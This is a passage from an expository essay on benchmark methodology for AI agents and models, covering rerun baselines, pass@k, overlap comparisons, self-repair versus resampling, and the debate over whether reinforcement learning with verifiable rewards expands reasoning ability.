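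A few runs of each method give a fairly precise estimate, because it pools all the cases. For A and B, the estimated excess of 12 has a standard deviation of 4.7 cases with two runs of each method, 2.9 with three and 0.8 with ten. With three runs of each, the evaluator can also start to identify which cases account for the excess. On average, about 14 cases pass in all three of B's runs and none of A's, and 12 of those are real differences.

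### Ten agents against ten runs of one agent

*Diversity Empowers Intelligence* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) made an early comparison that included reruns. It defined Union@k as the share of tasks that at least one of *k* attempts solves and Intersect@k as the share that all *k* attempts solve, whether the attempts came from one agent or several. The two measures are simple estimates of pass@k and pass^k when all the attempts come from one agent, but not when they come from several, because the attempts then have different success probabilities.

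Zhang, Yao and colleagues used the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite. They took one submission from each of ten agents on the public leaderboard, all scoring between 26% and 31%, and ran three open-source agents ten times each.

| Ten attempts by | Average score | Union@10 | Intersect@10 | Union divided by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten different agents | 26.6% | 54.3% | 4.7% | 2.0 |
| Agentless | 20.4% | 34.7% | 9.0% | 1.7 |
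| Aider | 21.7% | 38.0% | 10.7% | 1.8 |
| Moatless | 15.9% | 35.3% | 1.0% | 2.2 |

The paper concluded that different agents together solve more distinct tasks than repeated runs of one agent, in both absolute and relative terms. The absolute difference is large, but the relative claim is false for Moatless, whose runs together solved 2.2 times as many distinct tasks as its average run.

The rows are also hard to compare because their average scores differ. The three rerun agents were among the ten on the leaderboard and had scored 26.3% to 27.3% there, but they averaged 5 to 11 points less in the reruns. With 300 tasks, chance alone would rarely move a score by more than about 5 points, so something in the setup had probably changed. A fair baseline would be ten runs of each of the ten agents, with the agents scoring as well as they did on the leaderboard. Given the algebra, the ten agents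 would very likely still have the larger union, but the gap could be much smaller than the one between 54.3% and 38.0%.

In the first two attempts from each group, two different agents disagreed on 54 of the 300 tasks, while two runs of the same agent disagreed on 28 to 38, depending on which of three agents was rerun. If the two different agents were about as inconsistent as those three, roughly 50% to 70% of their disagreement was due to chance.

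A union is useful only if something can pick out the correct attempt. Zhang, Yao and colleagues had a language model review the candidate solutions and choose one for each task. With candidates from ten different agents, its choices solved 35.7% of the tasks, while a perfect reviewer would have solved 54.3%. Its choices beat the average attempt by 9.1 points. With candidates from ten runs of one agent, Moatless, the gain was 10.3 points, so the reviewer didn't always help more when the candidates came from different agents.

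Without reruns, such numbers are easy to overinterpret. Chen and Jiang (2024), in *Evaluating Software Development Agents*, compared single submissions from ten agents on SWE-bench Verified. At least one agent solved 330 of the 500 tasks, but all ten solved only 5.8%. They inferred that many tasks need capabilities specific to particular agents. Yet ten runs of Moatless, which all have the same capabilities, show a similar pattern, with 35.3% of tasks solved at least once and 1.0% solved every time.

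Chen and Jiang also point out that the agent HoneyComb solved 48 tasks that the top agent, Gru, did not. If these agents were as inconsistent as the three that Zhang, Yao and colleagues reran, each run would solve about 23 to 32 tasks that another run of the same agent did not. Half to two thirds of the 48 could therefore be due to chance. The rest may show a real difference between the agents, but we can't tell which tasks those are.

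### Three models against three runs of one model

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) provide a more recent pair of numbers in *Verus-SpecGym*, a benchmark of 581 problems. For each one, an agent must turn the description of a programming problem into a formal specification that accepts every valid input and correct output in a hidden test set and rejects the invalid and incorrect ones. The team ran GPT-5.3-Codex three times, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 once each. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published totals.

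| | Three runs of GPT-5.3-Codex | One run each of three models |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 57.8%, 55.9%, 56.6% | 77.8%, 57.8%, 51.1% |
| Passed in at least one run | 439 | 486 |
| Passed in all three runs | 202 | 214 |
| Passed in exactly one run | 90 | 101 |
| Disagreement between two runs, on average | 158 | 181 |

Two runs of Codex give different results on 158 problems, and two different models do so on only 23 more. Much of what Agarwal and colleagues call "substantial complementarity" between the three models could therefore be randomness. We don't know how often two runs of Gemini or Opus would differ. If they differed as often as two runs of Codex, the gap in scores between the models would alone account for 22 of the 23 extra problems. If Gemini is more consistent, which is plausible given its higher score, more of the disagreement reflects real differences between the models.

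Of the 101 problems that only one model passed, Gemini passed 84, and Codex and Opus passed the other 17 between them. When Codex was run three times, each run passed an average of 30 problems that the other two runs missed, which is more than the 17 for Codex and Opus combined. The figures mostly show that Gemini is the stronger model.

The union of 486 suggests that choosing the best answer from several models would help, as Agarwal and colleagues note. Adding Codex and Opus to Gemini's run gained 34 problems, but adding two more Codex runs to the first Codex run gained 103. Two more Gemini runs might well gain more than 34, so nobody can recommend the three-model combination over three Gemini runs without testing those runs.

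### Two agent programs on the same proofs

*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal et al., 2026) includes unusually complete overlap tables. The benchmark contains 341 theorems from advanced mathematical sources, already stated in the proof language Lean. An agent must write a proof that Lean's checker accepts, which often means building definitions and auxiliary results first. The agent can spend up to $200 on each theorem.

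In one experiment, the researchers ran Claude Opus 5 either in the "common loop", a simple agent program they used for all models, or in Anthropic's Claude Code. In another, they removed the textbook passage containing the informal proof. They calculated the p-values with the exact McNemar's test.

| Comparison | Both | Only the first | Only the second | Neither | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
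| Opus 5: Claude Code or common loop | 198 | 20 | 13 | 110 | 0.30 |
| Opus 5: with or without textbook | 198 | 6 | 2 | 135 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash: with or without textbook | 126 | 10 | 7 | 198 | 0.63 |

None of these differences is significant, although Claude Code solved 218 theorems and the common loop 211.

McNemar's test measures whether the 33 disagreements favor one side. Determining whether 33 is more than two runs of the same program would produce requires a baseline. To measure one, Arnal and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash three times each on a panel of 72 theorems. For each model, 69 of the 72 theorems had the same result in all three runs. Two runs of the same model therefore disagreed on two theorems on average. At that rate, they would disagree on nine or ten theorems on the full benchmark.

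This is far more consistent than Codex was at writing specifications. One likely reason is that an agent can submit its draft to Lean any number of times, so one run can include many failed attempts before a success. In the specification benchmark, the agent could check its work against only three examples.

The panel used neither Opus 5 nor Claude Code, so it is only indirect evidence about their consistency. The textbook experiment gives a better baseline. By the derivation above, the expected disagreement between two methods is at least the average disagreement between runs of the same method. Opus 5 with and without the textbook disagreed on eight theorems, so two runs of the common loop with Opus 5 should disagree on about eight at most. For chance alone to explain the 33 disagreements, two runs of Claude Code would have to disagree on about 58 theorems (the average of 8 and 58 is 33).

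That seems unlikely, so the two agent programs probably have different success probabilities on some theorems, even though neither is clearly better overall. The argument has two weak points. First, eight is a small count, and its expected value could be as high as 16. Second, consistency may depend on the reasoning setting, and the textbook runs appear to have used a lower setting than the comparison with Claude Code, since their totals match those of the lower-effort runs.

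Gemini solved 36 to 38 of the 72 theorems in the three ordinary runs. Without the tool that builds the whole project, it solved 24, which is a clear loss. Without the tool for searching Lean's library, it solved 35, which is too close to the ordinary range for one run to show a loss.

The nine models that Arnal and colleagues tested solved almost nested sets of theorems. In the median pair, the weaker model solved only two theorems that the stronger one missed. GPT-6 Astra solved 281 theorems, and all nine models together solved 282. If two runs of one model disagree on nine or ten theorems, each run solves about five that the other misses, which is more than the weaker model's two in the median pair. There is therefore little sign of specialization among these models, and the results for each mathematical subject didn't show any either.

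### Explaining a single exclusive pass

Researchers often read the transcripts of exclusive passes to find out why one method succeeded. For example, Opus 5 proved Rouché's theorem, a result about counting the zeros of complex functions, only when it had the textbook, whose argument it followed. Without the textbook, it built much of what it needed but stopped before the last step. Arnal and colleagues describe four such theorems, and two that Opus proved only without the textbook, using arguments better suited to Lean. They conclude that the textbook's effect varies by theorem.

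The transcripts show that Opus used the textbook when it had it, but not that it would have failed again without it. Opus attempted each theorem only once in each condition, and the eight disagreements are about as many as we would expect from reruns, based on the panel. Running those eight theorems five more times in each condition would mostly settle whether the textbook made the difference, at a small fraction of the original cost.

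The explanation for the 20 theorems that only Claude Code solved has a similar problem. In 18 of them, both agent programs took the same mathematical approach, but the common loop stopped before finishing. Arnal and colleagues attribute this mainly to Claude Code's efficiency and persistence. Persistence is a reasonable explanation, but an equally persistent agent could also stop early in an unlucky run. Examining how Claude Code failed on the 13 theorems that only the common loop solved would help test this explanation. If it also stopped just short of a proof on most of those, persistence would explain much less.

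*Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (2026) compares a strong model working alone with a pair in which a manager model directs a worker. Of 50 programming tasks, both approaches solved 28, only the pair solved four, and only the single model solved one. The paper attributes the four to the manager's systematic exploration of many files and the one to the single model's freedom to debug repeatedly. But the four-to-one split is not statistically significant (p = 0.375). Some agents also get different results on at least 10% of tasks when run twice without any changes, so these five differences may be random.

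### Overlaps averaged over several runs

Running every method repeatedly doesn't help if the evaluator doesn't compare each method's runs with one another. In *Testuary*, Kammler and Sobania (2026) compared programs that write software tests. They made small changes to 45 Python files and recorded which of the changed versions (*mutants*) each generated set of tests detected. Each mutant is a test case here, and a method passes it if its tests detect the mutant.

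Each method was run three times. For each pair of methods, every run of one was compared with every run of the other, and the nine overlaps were averaged. Averaging makes the result less sensitive to one lucky run, but it doesn't remove disagreement caused by randomness, because all nine comparisons contain it. The published figure omits comparisons between runs of the same method, although three runs provide three such pairs for each method.

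The main result is that Testuary, the new method, detected more than 99.9% of the mutants that each competitor detected. Chance can have little effect on this overlap because Testuary detected 98.6% of all mutants, so the result doesn't depend on the missing baseline.

The overlaps among the weaker methods are harder to interpret. CoverUp, an older agent, detected most of the mutants that two search-based tools detected. It may consistently miss the rest, or it might detect them on another run. Even its average detection rate varied from 65.9% to 69.7% over the three runs.

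Another result in the same paper suggests that such variation can be large. Kammler and Sobania had a model generate 25 sets of tests from the same prompt. Each set detected 70.4% of the mutants on average, while all 25 together detected 83.0%, so the sets differed considerably in which mutants they detected.

### Unequal numbers of runs

Each additional run can only add cases to the union of a method's passed cases and remove them from the intersection. Comparing methods with different numbers of runs can therefore reverse a result. In the following table, a case counts as passed if the method passed it at least once.

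| Runs of A | Runs of B | Only A passed | Only B passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30 | 42 |
| 3 | 1 | 52.5 | 19.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 13.1 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 12.1 |

With three runs of A and one of B, the weaker method appears to have far more abilities of its own. With ten runs of each, nearly all the exclusive passes due to luck disappear, because if both methods pass a case about half the time, each will almost certainly pass it at least once.

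*Scaling Trajectories for Complex Tasks through Recursive Self-Rewrite* (2026) reports which of 2,929 tasks three agent programs solved, and presents the tasks that only one program solved as a sign of complementary strengths. The counts include all recorded attempts, and the paper states that the programs had different numbers of attempts. A program with more attempts would have more tasks that only it solved, even if all three were equally good.

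The union of the test cases passed by several methods also draws on more attempts than any one method had. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), ten models each attempted 157 planning tasks once. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 126, and the ten together completed 142. The other nine models had nine attempts in total at each task Astra failed, so a fair comparison would give Astra ten attempts per task. Only eight tasks were completed by all ten models, and the size of this intersection depends heavily on the weakest models and on how many models took part.

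*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* interprets a similar result more cautiously. Six configurations of one small coding agent solved 50 of 70 tasks between them, while the best configuration alone solved 44. The paper describes the six-task difference as an upper limit on the gain from choosing the right configuration for each task. It adds that this figure is inflated, because a task that a configuration solves only half the time is likely to be solved in at least one of six runs.

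*CWE-bench* (2026) gives every agent four attempts at each of 250 security repair tasks, which makes it fair to compare the sets of tasks they solved. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks at least once that GPT-6 Astra never solved, and Astra solved 17 that Opus never solved. Some of these differences could still be due to luck. Opus solved 66 tasks in some attempts but not others, and Astra did the same on 44. An agent with a one in five chance of solving a task will fail all four attempts 41% of the time.

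The derivation still applies if a test case counts as passed when an agent passes it at least once in four runs, but the baseline is then a second set of four runs by each agent. An evaluator with only four runs per agent can split them into two pairs and compare which test cases each pair solved.

### Rerunning only the failures

To save money, developers often test a new method only on the cases that the old one failed. Some of those failures happened by chance, so the new method will appear to fix cases even if it is no better.

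In a typical run, method A fails 180 of the 300 cases. If the evaluator reruns those 180 without changing anything, A passes 30 of them. Adding these to the original 120 passes raises the score from 40% to 50%, which is A's pass@2 because the failed cases had a second attempt. If the evaluator had also rerun the 120 cases that A passed, about 30 of them would have failed, and the second run would have scored about 40% again.

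Real systems show the same effect. In the specification synthesis experiment by Ma and colleagues, rerunning with no changes would turn roughly a quarter of the failures into passes.

Of the 180 test cases that method A failed, method B passes 42, but A itself passes 30 on a second attempt, so B's true advantage is 12 cases. Running both methods only on A's failures is enough in this example because B is never worse than A. In general, it misses the cases that the new method breaks. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) accordingly counts four outcomes for each change to an agent: failures that become passes, passes that remain passes, passes that become failures, and failures that remain failures. It advises reading the repairs together with the passes preserved or lost.

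*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) applies a similar control in the middle of a task to test procedures meant to help an agent recover after something goes wrong. The experiment copies the agent's state at that point, applies the recovery procedure to one copy, and lets the other continue without it. Many agents would have succeeded without the procedure, so a high success rate alone doesn't show that the procedure helped. Because the experiment replays the agent deterministically, a difference between the two copies comes from the procedure. If the agent sampled its answers, each copy would need several continuations to separate the procedure's effect from chance.

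The same bias affects any set of cases that an evaluator chooses by their results. If an evaluator builds a "hard" benchmark from the 180 cases that A failed and keeps A's old results, A scores 0% on it and B scores 23%. With new trials, A scores 17%. Choosing cases this way is fine if the evaluator discards the results used to choose them and runs every method again.

It also happens when researchers choose the methods by their results. In the planning experiment with ten models, the best of the 45 pairs completed 137 tasks between them. Picking the pair with the largest union favors pairs that were lucky on different tasks, and a new run of both models would probably complete fewer tasks.

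### Comparing costs on common successes

Arnal and colleagues compared efficiency on only the 129 theorems that all nine models had proved, so that a model wouldn't look expensive just because it solved harder theorems. For each theorem, they divided each model's cost by the median cost of the nine. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the lowest typical ratio, 0.19. GPT-6 Astra needed the fewest turns, with a ratio of 0.28.

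However, the 129 theorems are easier than the benchmark as a whole. Astra's proofs were much longer on theorems that few models solved. More than half of the money in the experiment went to the 125 theorems that at most one model proved, and the comparison can't include any of these. A model that is cheap on easy theorems may not be cheap on these harder ones, and the ratios don't measure this. The set also depends on the weakest models included, so adding another weak model would shrink it and could change the ratios of all the others.

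The restriction selects successful runs as well as easy cases. Across the nine models, a failed run cost about $57 on average and a successful one about $28, partly because runs on hard theorems cost more and fail more often. A model whose failed runs are expensive can look economical if only its successful runs are counted.

On the 20 theorems that only Claude Code proved, it spent a median of $56, compared with $120 for the common loop. Because the theorems were selected by outcome, this compares Claude Code's successful runs with the common loop's failed ones. The common loop might well have spent less on the 13 theorems that only it proved.

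Comparing only the cases that both methods passed does less harm when the methods pass nearly the same cases. Opus 5 proved 206 theorems in at least one condition, with or without the textbook, and 198 in both. On those 198, the median ratio of proof lengths was 1.00, and leaving out the other eight could hardly have changed that. For methods with very different scores, it is better to count how many cases each method passes out of the full set within a given budget, as Arnal and colleagues do in their main results. Hard cases and failed runs then count against a method, and the evaluator doesn't have to choose cases by their outcome.

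## Comparing methods at an equal number of attempts

A method that retries, revises or votes can attempt each test case more than once. In the invented benchmark, rerunning method A's failures raises its score from 40% to 50%, so a "self-correction" step that just starts over when the tests fail would show the same 10-point gain. That gain would be statistically significant in a paired test against single attempts, and it is real, but it comes entirely from the extra trials.

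### The baseline depends on what picks the answer

If a method can make up to *k* attempts and stops when one passes the tests used for scoring, the fair baseline is the plain method's pass@k. Only a score above that baseline is evidence that revising an answer helps more than trying again from scratch.

If the method has to submit one answer without seeing those tests, pass@k is too generous, because it assumes that something recognizes the right answer. Suppose A answers each question three times and submits the most common answer. On a case that A passes half the time, at least two of the three answers are right with probability 0.5. If exactly one is right and the two wrong answers differ, choosing randomly among the three adds another 0.125. Voting therefore scores between 40% and 45% on the benchmark, while pass@3 is 55%. A method in which three copies of A debate and agree on an answer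 should be compared with voting, because both submit a single answer. If it scores 48%, it does better than voting, even though it scores below pass@3.

Programming methods can often see some public tests, but not the hidden tests that decide the score. In that case, the baseline should draw the same number of plain attempts as the method and choose among them using only the public tests.

### Self-repair against fresh attempts

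In self-repair, a model reads the error from its failed program and writes a new version. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of self-repair with independent sampling at equal budgets. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a 13-billion-parameter Code Llama on HumanEval and on 300 interview and competition problems from APPS. The model wrote several independent programs and then one or more repairs of each. If the programs and repairs totalled 20, the baseline was pass@20 without repair.

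Varied starting points helped more than repeated repairs of the same program. For GPT-4 on APPS, ten initial programs with one repair each scored 1.05 times the baseline. Two initial programs with ten repairs each, 22 programs in total, scored 0.97 times the baseline for the same number of programs. The largest gain for GPT-4 was 8%, but that is the best of more than a dozen settings.

Better explanations also helped. When human programmers explained GPT-4's errors, the share of successful repairs rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. Explanations from a stronger model let weaker models beat their baselines at every budget, although this comparison does not hold resources equal, since the stronger model could have written the program itself.

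*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) added a placebo condition. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder attempted 378 short Python tasks, with up to eight retries after a failure. In one condition, each retry repeated the original prompt. In the placebo condition, the prompt also included the failed program and a notice that it was wrong. A third condition also included the failing input and the expected output.

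The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, passed 56.6% of the tasks at first, 68.8% after retries with feedback and 74.9% with fresh attempts. The placebo also gave 68.8%, so the test output added nothing measurable. Seeing the failed program lowered the pass rate, probably because models shown a failed program tend to write it again. Between 33% and 68% of those retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. For the 7-billion-parameter model, no method differed significantly from fresh attempts.

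Verma reports that seeing the failed program does less harm as first attempts improve, with a correlation of 0.96 over six configurations. Part of this trend arises because weaker models have more failures to retry. Per failed task, seeing the failed program lowered the chance of success by 14 to 18 percentage points in the four weakest configurations and by 11 and 7 points in the two strongest, so the trend depends mostly on the two strongest configurations.

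Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, found repair more competitive. On HumanEval, five rounds of repair beat pass@5 for Llama 3.3 70B (93.3% to 90.9%) and Llama 4 Scout (89.6% to 86.0%), tied for Qwen3 32B, and lost for Llama 3.1 8B (76.8% to 79.9%). Repair ran at temperature zero and resampling at 0.8, so the comparison does not separate the effect of repair from that of temperature. The margins are also small. Repair's lead with the 70B model is four problems out of 164, and when Arimbur ran the same repair procedure in another experiment, the model scored 87.8% after two repairs, compared with 90.9% in this one.

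Arimbur also concludes that repair uses fewer tokens than resampling, 112,000 against 231,000 for the 70B model. But repair stopped at the first success, while the resampling total appears to cover all five samples for every problem. If resampling had also stopped at the first success, it would have needed roughly 70,000 tokens. In Verma's experiment, where both methods stopped early, resampling used the fewest tokens at every model size.

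None of these comparisons used a current frontier model, but the results for the larger models suggest that repair would do at least as well as resampling on frontier models. Coding agents now run tests and revise their code many times within a single trial, so an equal-budget comparison between agents has to equalize the tokens used or money spent rather than the number of trials.

### What a second model contributes

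Some systems have one model write a draft and another revise it. If the reviser is the stronger model, it might have done just as well without the draft. Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, separated these possibilities with four conditions:

- The drafting model answers alone.
- The reviewer revises the real draft.
- The reviewer answers alone, with the same prompt as the drafting model.
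- The reviewer gets the revision prompt with an empty draft, such as a Python function that does nothing.

The total gain from revision is then exactly the sum of three parts. *Re-solving* is the reviewer's score when answering alone minus the drafter's score. *Scaffold* is the change in the reviewer's score when it revises an empty draft instead of answering alone. *Content* is the change in its score when it revises the real draft instead of an empty one.

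In pair 1, Gemini Flash Lite drafted and GPT-5-mini revised. In pair 2, GPT-4o-mini drafted and Gemini Flash revised. The benchmarks were 198 multiple-choice graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), 451 multiple-choice expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), and 1,054 competitive programming problems (LiveCodeBench).

| Points gained | Total | Re-solving | Scaffold | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
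| GPQA, pair 1 | +17.7 | +14.6 | −1.5 | +4.5 |
| GPQA, pair 2 | +54.0 | +56.6 | +0.5 | −3.0 |
| HLE, pair 1 | +7.5 | +4.9 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
| HLE, pair 2 | +26.2 | +30.4 | −1.8 | −2.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, pair 1 | +33.3 | +10.5 | +25.9 | −3.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, pair 2 | +49.6 | +14.6 | +42.9 | −7.9 |

Ning and colleagues tested each part with McNemar's test. The effect of re-solving was significant in all six rows. On the multiple-choice questions, neither the scaffold nor the content had a significant effect, so most of what looks like correction there is the stronger model answering the question itself. They describe the content effect as near zero, which is too strong for pair 1 on GPQA, where the real draft turned 16 wrong answers into right ones and 7 right answers into wrong ones, and the 95% interval runs from about 0 to +9 points.

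On the programming problems, both scaffold and content were significant, and the weaker model's draft lowered scores. The empty-draft condition needs only one model call, yet it beat the two-call pipeline in both pairs. The empty draft, a function that does nothing, raised GPT-5-mini's score from 61.1% to 87.0%. Ning and colleagues think it prompts the model to produce a complete program that handles input and output properly. The wording may matter as much, because the direct prompt tells the model to write code with no explanation, while the revision prompt tells it to review carefully. They did not test the review wording without an empty draft, so a better direct prompt might achieve the same gain.

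Each condition had one trial per question, but Ning and colleagues also swapped the models' roles, so each model happened to answer alone twice with the same prompt. GPT-5-mini solved 644 of the programming problems in one run and 627 in the other. That difference of 17 problems is about half the content effect for pair 1, which was 33 problems.

When the roles were swapped, strong drafts helped weak reviewers. On GPQA, the content effect was +14.6 points for one pair and +26.8 for the other. But the weak reviewers still made the answers worse overall. In the second pair, the drafts scored 89.9% and the revisions 57.6%, so it would have been better to submit the drafts unrevised.

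The design controls for which model does the work but not for the number of attempts, since revision uses two calls and the reviewer working alone uses one. The missing baseline would be two independent answers from the reviewer. On programming problems where the system can run the tests, it would use them to choose the better answer.

### Reinforcement learning and pass@k at large k

The same issue is central to a dispute about how developers train reasoning models. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a model answers each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the passing answers more likely. This raises pass@1, often by a lot. But the trained model may only be solving in one attempt the problems that the *base model* (the model before this training) could solve in many. Milletarì and Kundu's results on business tasks fit this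 explanation, because the trained model's lead almost vanished by *k* = 20.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models against versions trained with reinforcement learning, at equal numbers of attempts. It tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B on six math benchmarks, and made similar comparisons on programming and visual reasoning. The largest *k* was 128 on most of the math benchmarks and 1,024 on two small sets of competition problems. The trained models scored higher at *k* = 1, but the base models caught up or overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32B base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at *k* = 128.

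In a further experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 42.5% | 64.3% |

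The base model solved more than two thirds of the new problems at least once, although its average success probability was only 10%. During training, pass@1 rose while pass@256 fell. After 450 steps, pass@256 on the new problems had dropped by 43 problems. Random variation in the sampled answers would give that difference a standard deviation of at most 20 problems, so the decline is probably real, though it comes from one training run.

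After 150 steps, the difference is only seven problems. Yue and colleagues also compared six training algorithms. At *k* = 256, three of the trained models scored slightly above the base model on the new problems and three slightly below, and all six scored slightly above it on MATH500. These results are better described as the base model catching up with the trained models than as overtaking them.

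They also compared which problems each model solved. On the 30 problems of AIME'24, the base model solved 23 and the trained model 19, all of which were among the 23. On a stretch of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model 20, with 19 in common. The comparison doesn't include a second set of attempts by the base model as a baseline. A model with a 1 in 1,024 chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 37% chance of failing all 1,024 attempts, so luck may explain some of the four AIME problems that only the base model solved. An exact McNemar test on this four-to-zero split gives a p-value of 0.125.

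Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that all the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model. Their direct evidence is that the base model assigns high probability to the trained model's answers, but they checked this on only two AIME problems. The pass@k curves are better evidence. They also show that pass@k can detect when training expands the range of problems a model can solve, because a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions (*distillation*) stayed above its base model at every *k*.

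### Lucky passes

With enough attempts, guessing also solves problems. The table shows the chance of at least one pass for three small success probabilities. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right one time in 1,000.

| Attempts | Guessing among 30 answers | Guessing an AIME answer | Success probability of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 10 | 29% | 1% | 10% |
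| 256 | over 99.9% | 23% | 92% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 64% | over 99.9% |

A program that guessed AIME answers at random would be expected to get 19 of the 30 problems right at least once in 1,024 attempts per problem, as many as the trained model did. Real models don't guess evenly over all 1,000 possible answers, but getting a problem right at least once in that many attempts is weak evidence of ability unless someone reads the reasoning.

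Yue and colleagues read some of the models' reasoning. On GSM8K problems that a model answered correctly less than 5% of the time, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME'24, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model had one for five of six and the trained model for four of six. This is good evidence that the base model's rare successes are not all luck, but six problems are too few to determine how many are. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, since a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

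*Beyond Pass@k*, in this case the 2025 paper on "breadth-depth metrics" by Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, proposes counting only problems that a model solves with some minimum reliability. Cover@*τ* is the share of problems with a success probability of at least *τ*. It has an exact relation to pass@k. On a single problem, 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> is the integral of its own derivative, *k*(1 − *τ*)<sup>*k*−1</sup>, from 0 to *p*. Averaging over problems gives:

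pass@k = ∫ *k*(1 − *τ*)<sup>*k*−1</sup> Cover@*τ* d*τ*, with *τ* running from 0 to 1

pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@*τ* over all thresholds. Half of the weight falls on thresholds below 21% for *k* = 3, and below 0.3% for *k* = 256.

On one set of probability questions with only 30 possible answers, the base model reached a pass@k of 100% at *k* = 8,192. Across five types of math problem that differed from the training problems, the base model solved an average of 14.9% of problems at least 20% of the time, and 1.1% at least 80% of the time. Training with GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, raised these figures to 22.7% and 12.0%.

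These numbers show that training makes a model far more dependable. They don't refute Yue and colleagues' claim, because a 20% threshold also discards valid solutions that the base model finds once in a hundred attempts.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) address the claim more directly in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the written reasoning are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with its trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B, and used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge each solution several times. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as before, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every *k* up to 1,024 on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The gap was especially clear on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base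 model's training data ended.

Wen and colleagues found little difference on MATH500 and AMC'23, and no improvement on Minerva. They suggest that the base model already solves most MATH500 and AMC'23 problems within a few attempts, and that Minerva's physics problems and free-form answers are too unlike the training data.

This comparison depends on the judge's accuracy, which is its weak point. At large *k*, the judge may accept a flawed solution by chance, and one such mistake among hundreds of solutions is enough to count the problem as solved. That error would mostly favor the base model, so it can't explain the trained model's lead. The lead could be explained by a judge that rejects valid but untidy reasoning, because base models often write untidily. Wen and colleagues checked some judgments by hand and found the gap under both their strictest and most lenient ways of combining the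 judge's verdicts, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Training on problems the base model cannot solve

Another reply is that the early experiments used too little training and problems that were too familiar. Wen and colleagues describe two 2025 projects that support this. ProRL reported new reasoning patterns after prolonged training, but also some loss in pass@k. AceReason-Nemotron reported significant gains in pass@k up to *k* = 1,024. Longer training can't be the whole explanation, since it lowered pass@256 in Yue and colleagues' experiment.

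The choice of problems probably matters more. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found in controlled experiments that reinforcement learning raised pass@128 above the base model's only when earlier training had not covered the task heavily and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. This would explain why standard math and programming benchmarks show no such gain while some synthetic tasks do.

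*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes the mechanism. If none of the model's attempts at a problem succeeds, training has no successful solution to reinforce, so the model learns nothing from the problems that most need new reasoning. The paper argues that training needs some external structure before rewards on such problems become informative. If that structure includes a stronger model's solutions, success would not refute Yue and colleagues, who already accept that a model can learn new reasoning from a stronger one.

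*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by improving small steps that the model can already do. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each right half the time. It would solve the problem about once in a million attempts, so 1,024 attempts would almost certainly find no solution. If training raised its accuracy on each step to 95%, it would solve the problem 36% of the time. This could be seen as a new ability or as a solution that the base model could already reach, though very rarely.

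The dispute was still open in late 2026. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) treats a fall in pass@256 alongside a rise in pass@1 as a fault for developers to diagnose, and *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) describes whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities as debated. The evidence supports a narrower version of Yue and colleagues' claim. Standard training on familiar kinds of problem mostly makes solutions the model could already produce more likely, and can lose some rare ones, but this is not a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

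### Ten trials or several hundred

An evaluator with ten trials per case could not have found this pattern. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it fails all ten trials about 90% of the time, and the problem looks like one it can never solve. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) stops at 16 attempts, where several trained models still lead their base models by a clear margin, and interprets the lead as a sign of new reasoning patterns. But a base model with the same 1% chance has a pass@16 of about 15% and a pass@256 of about 92%, so a lead at 16 attempts is compatible with either side of the dispute.

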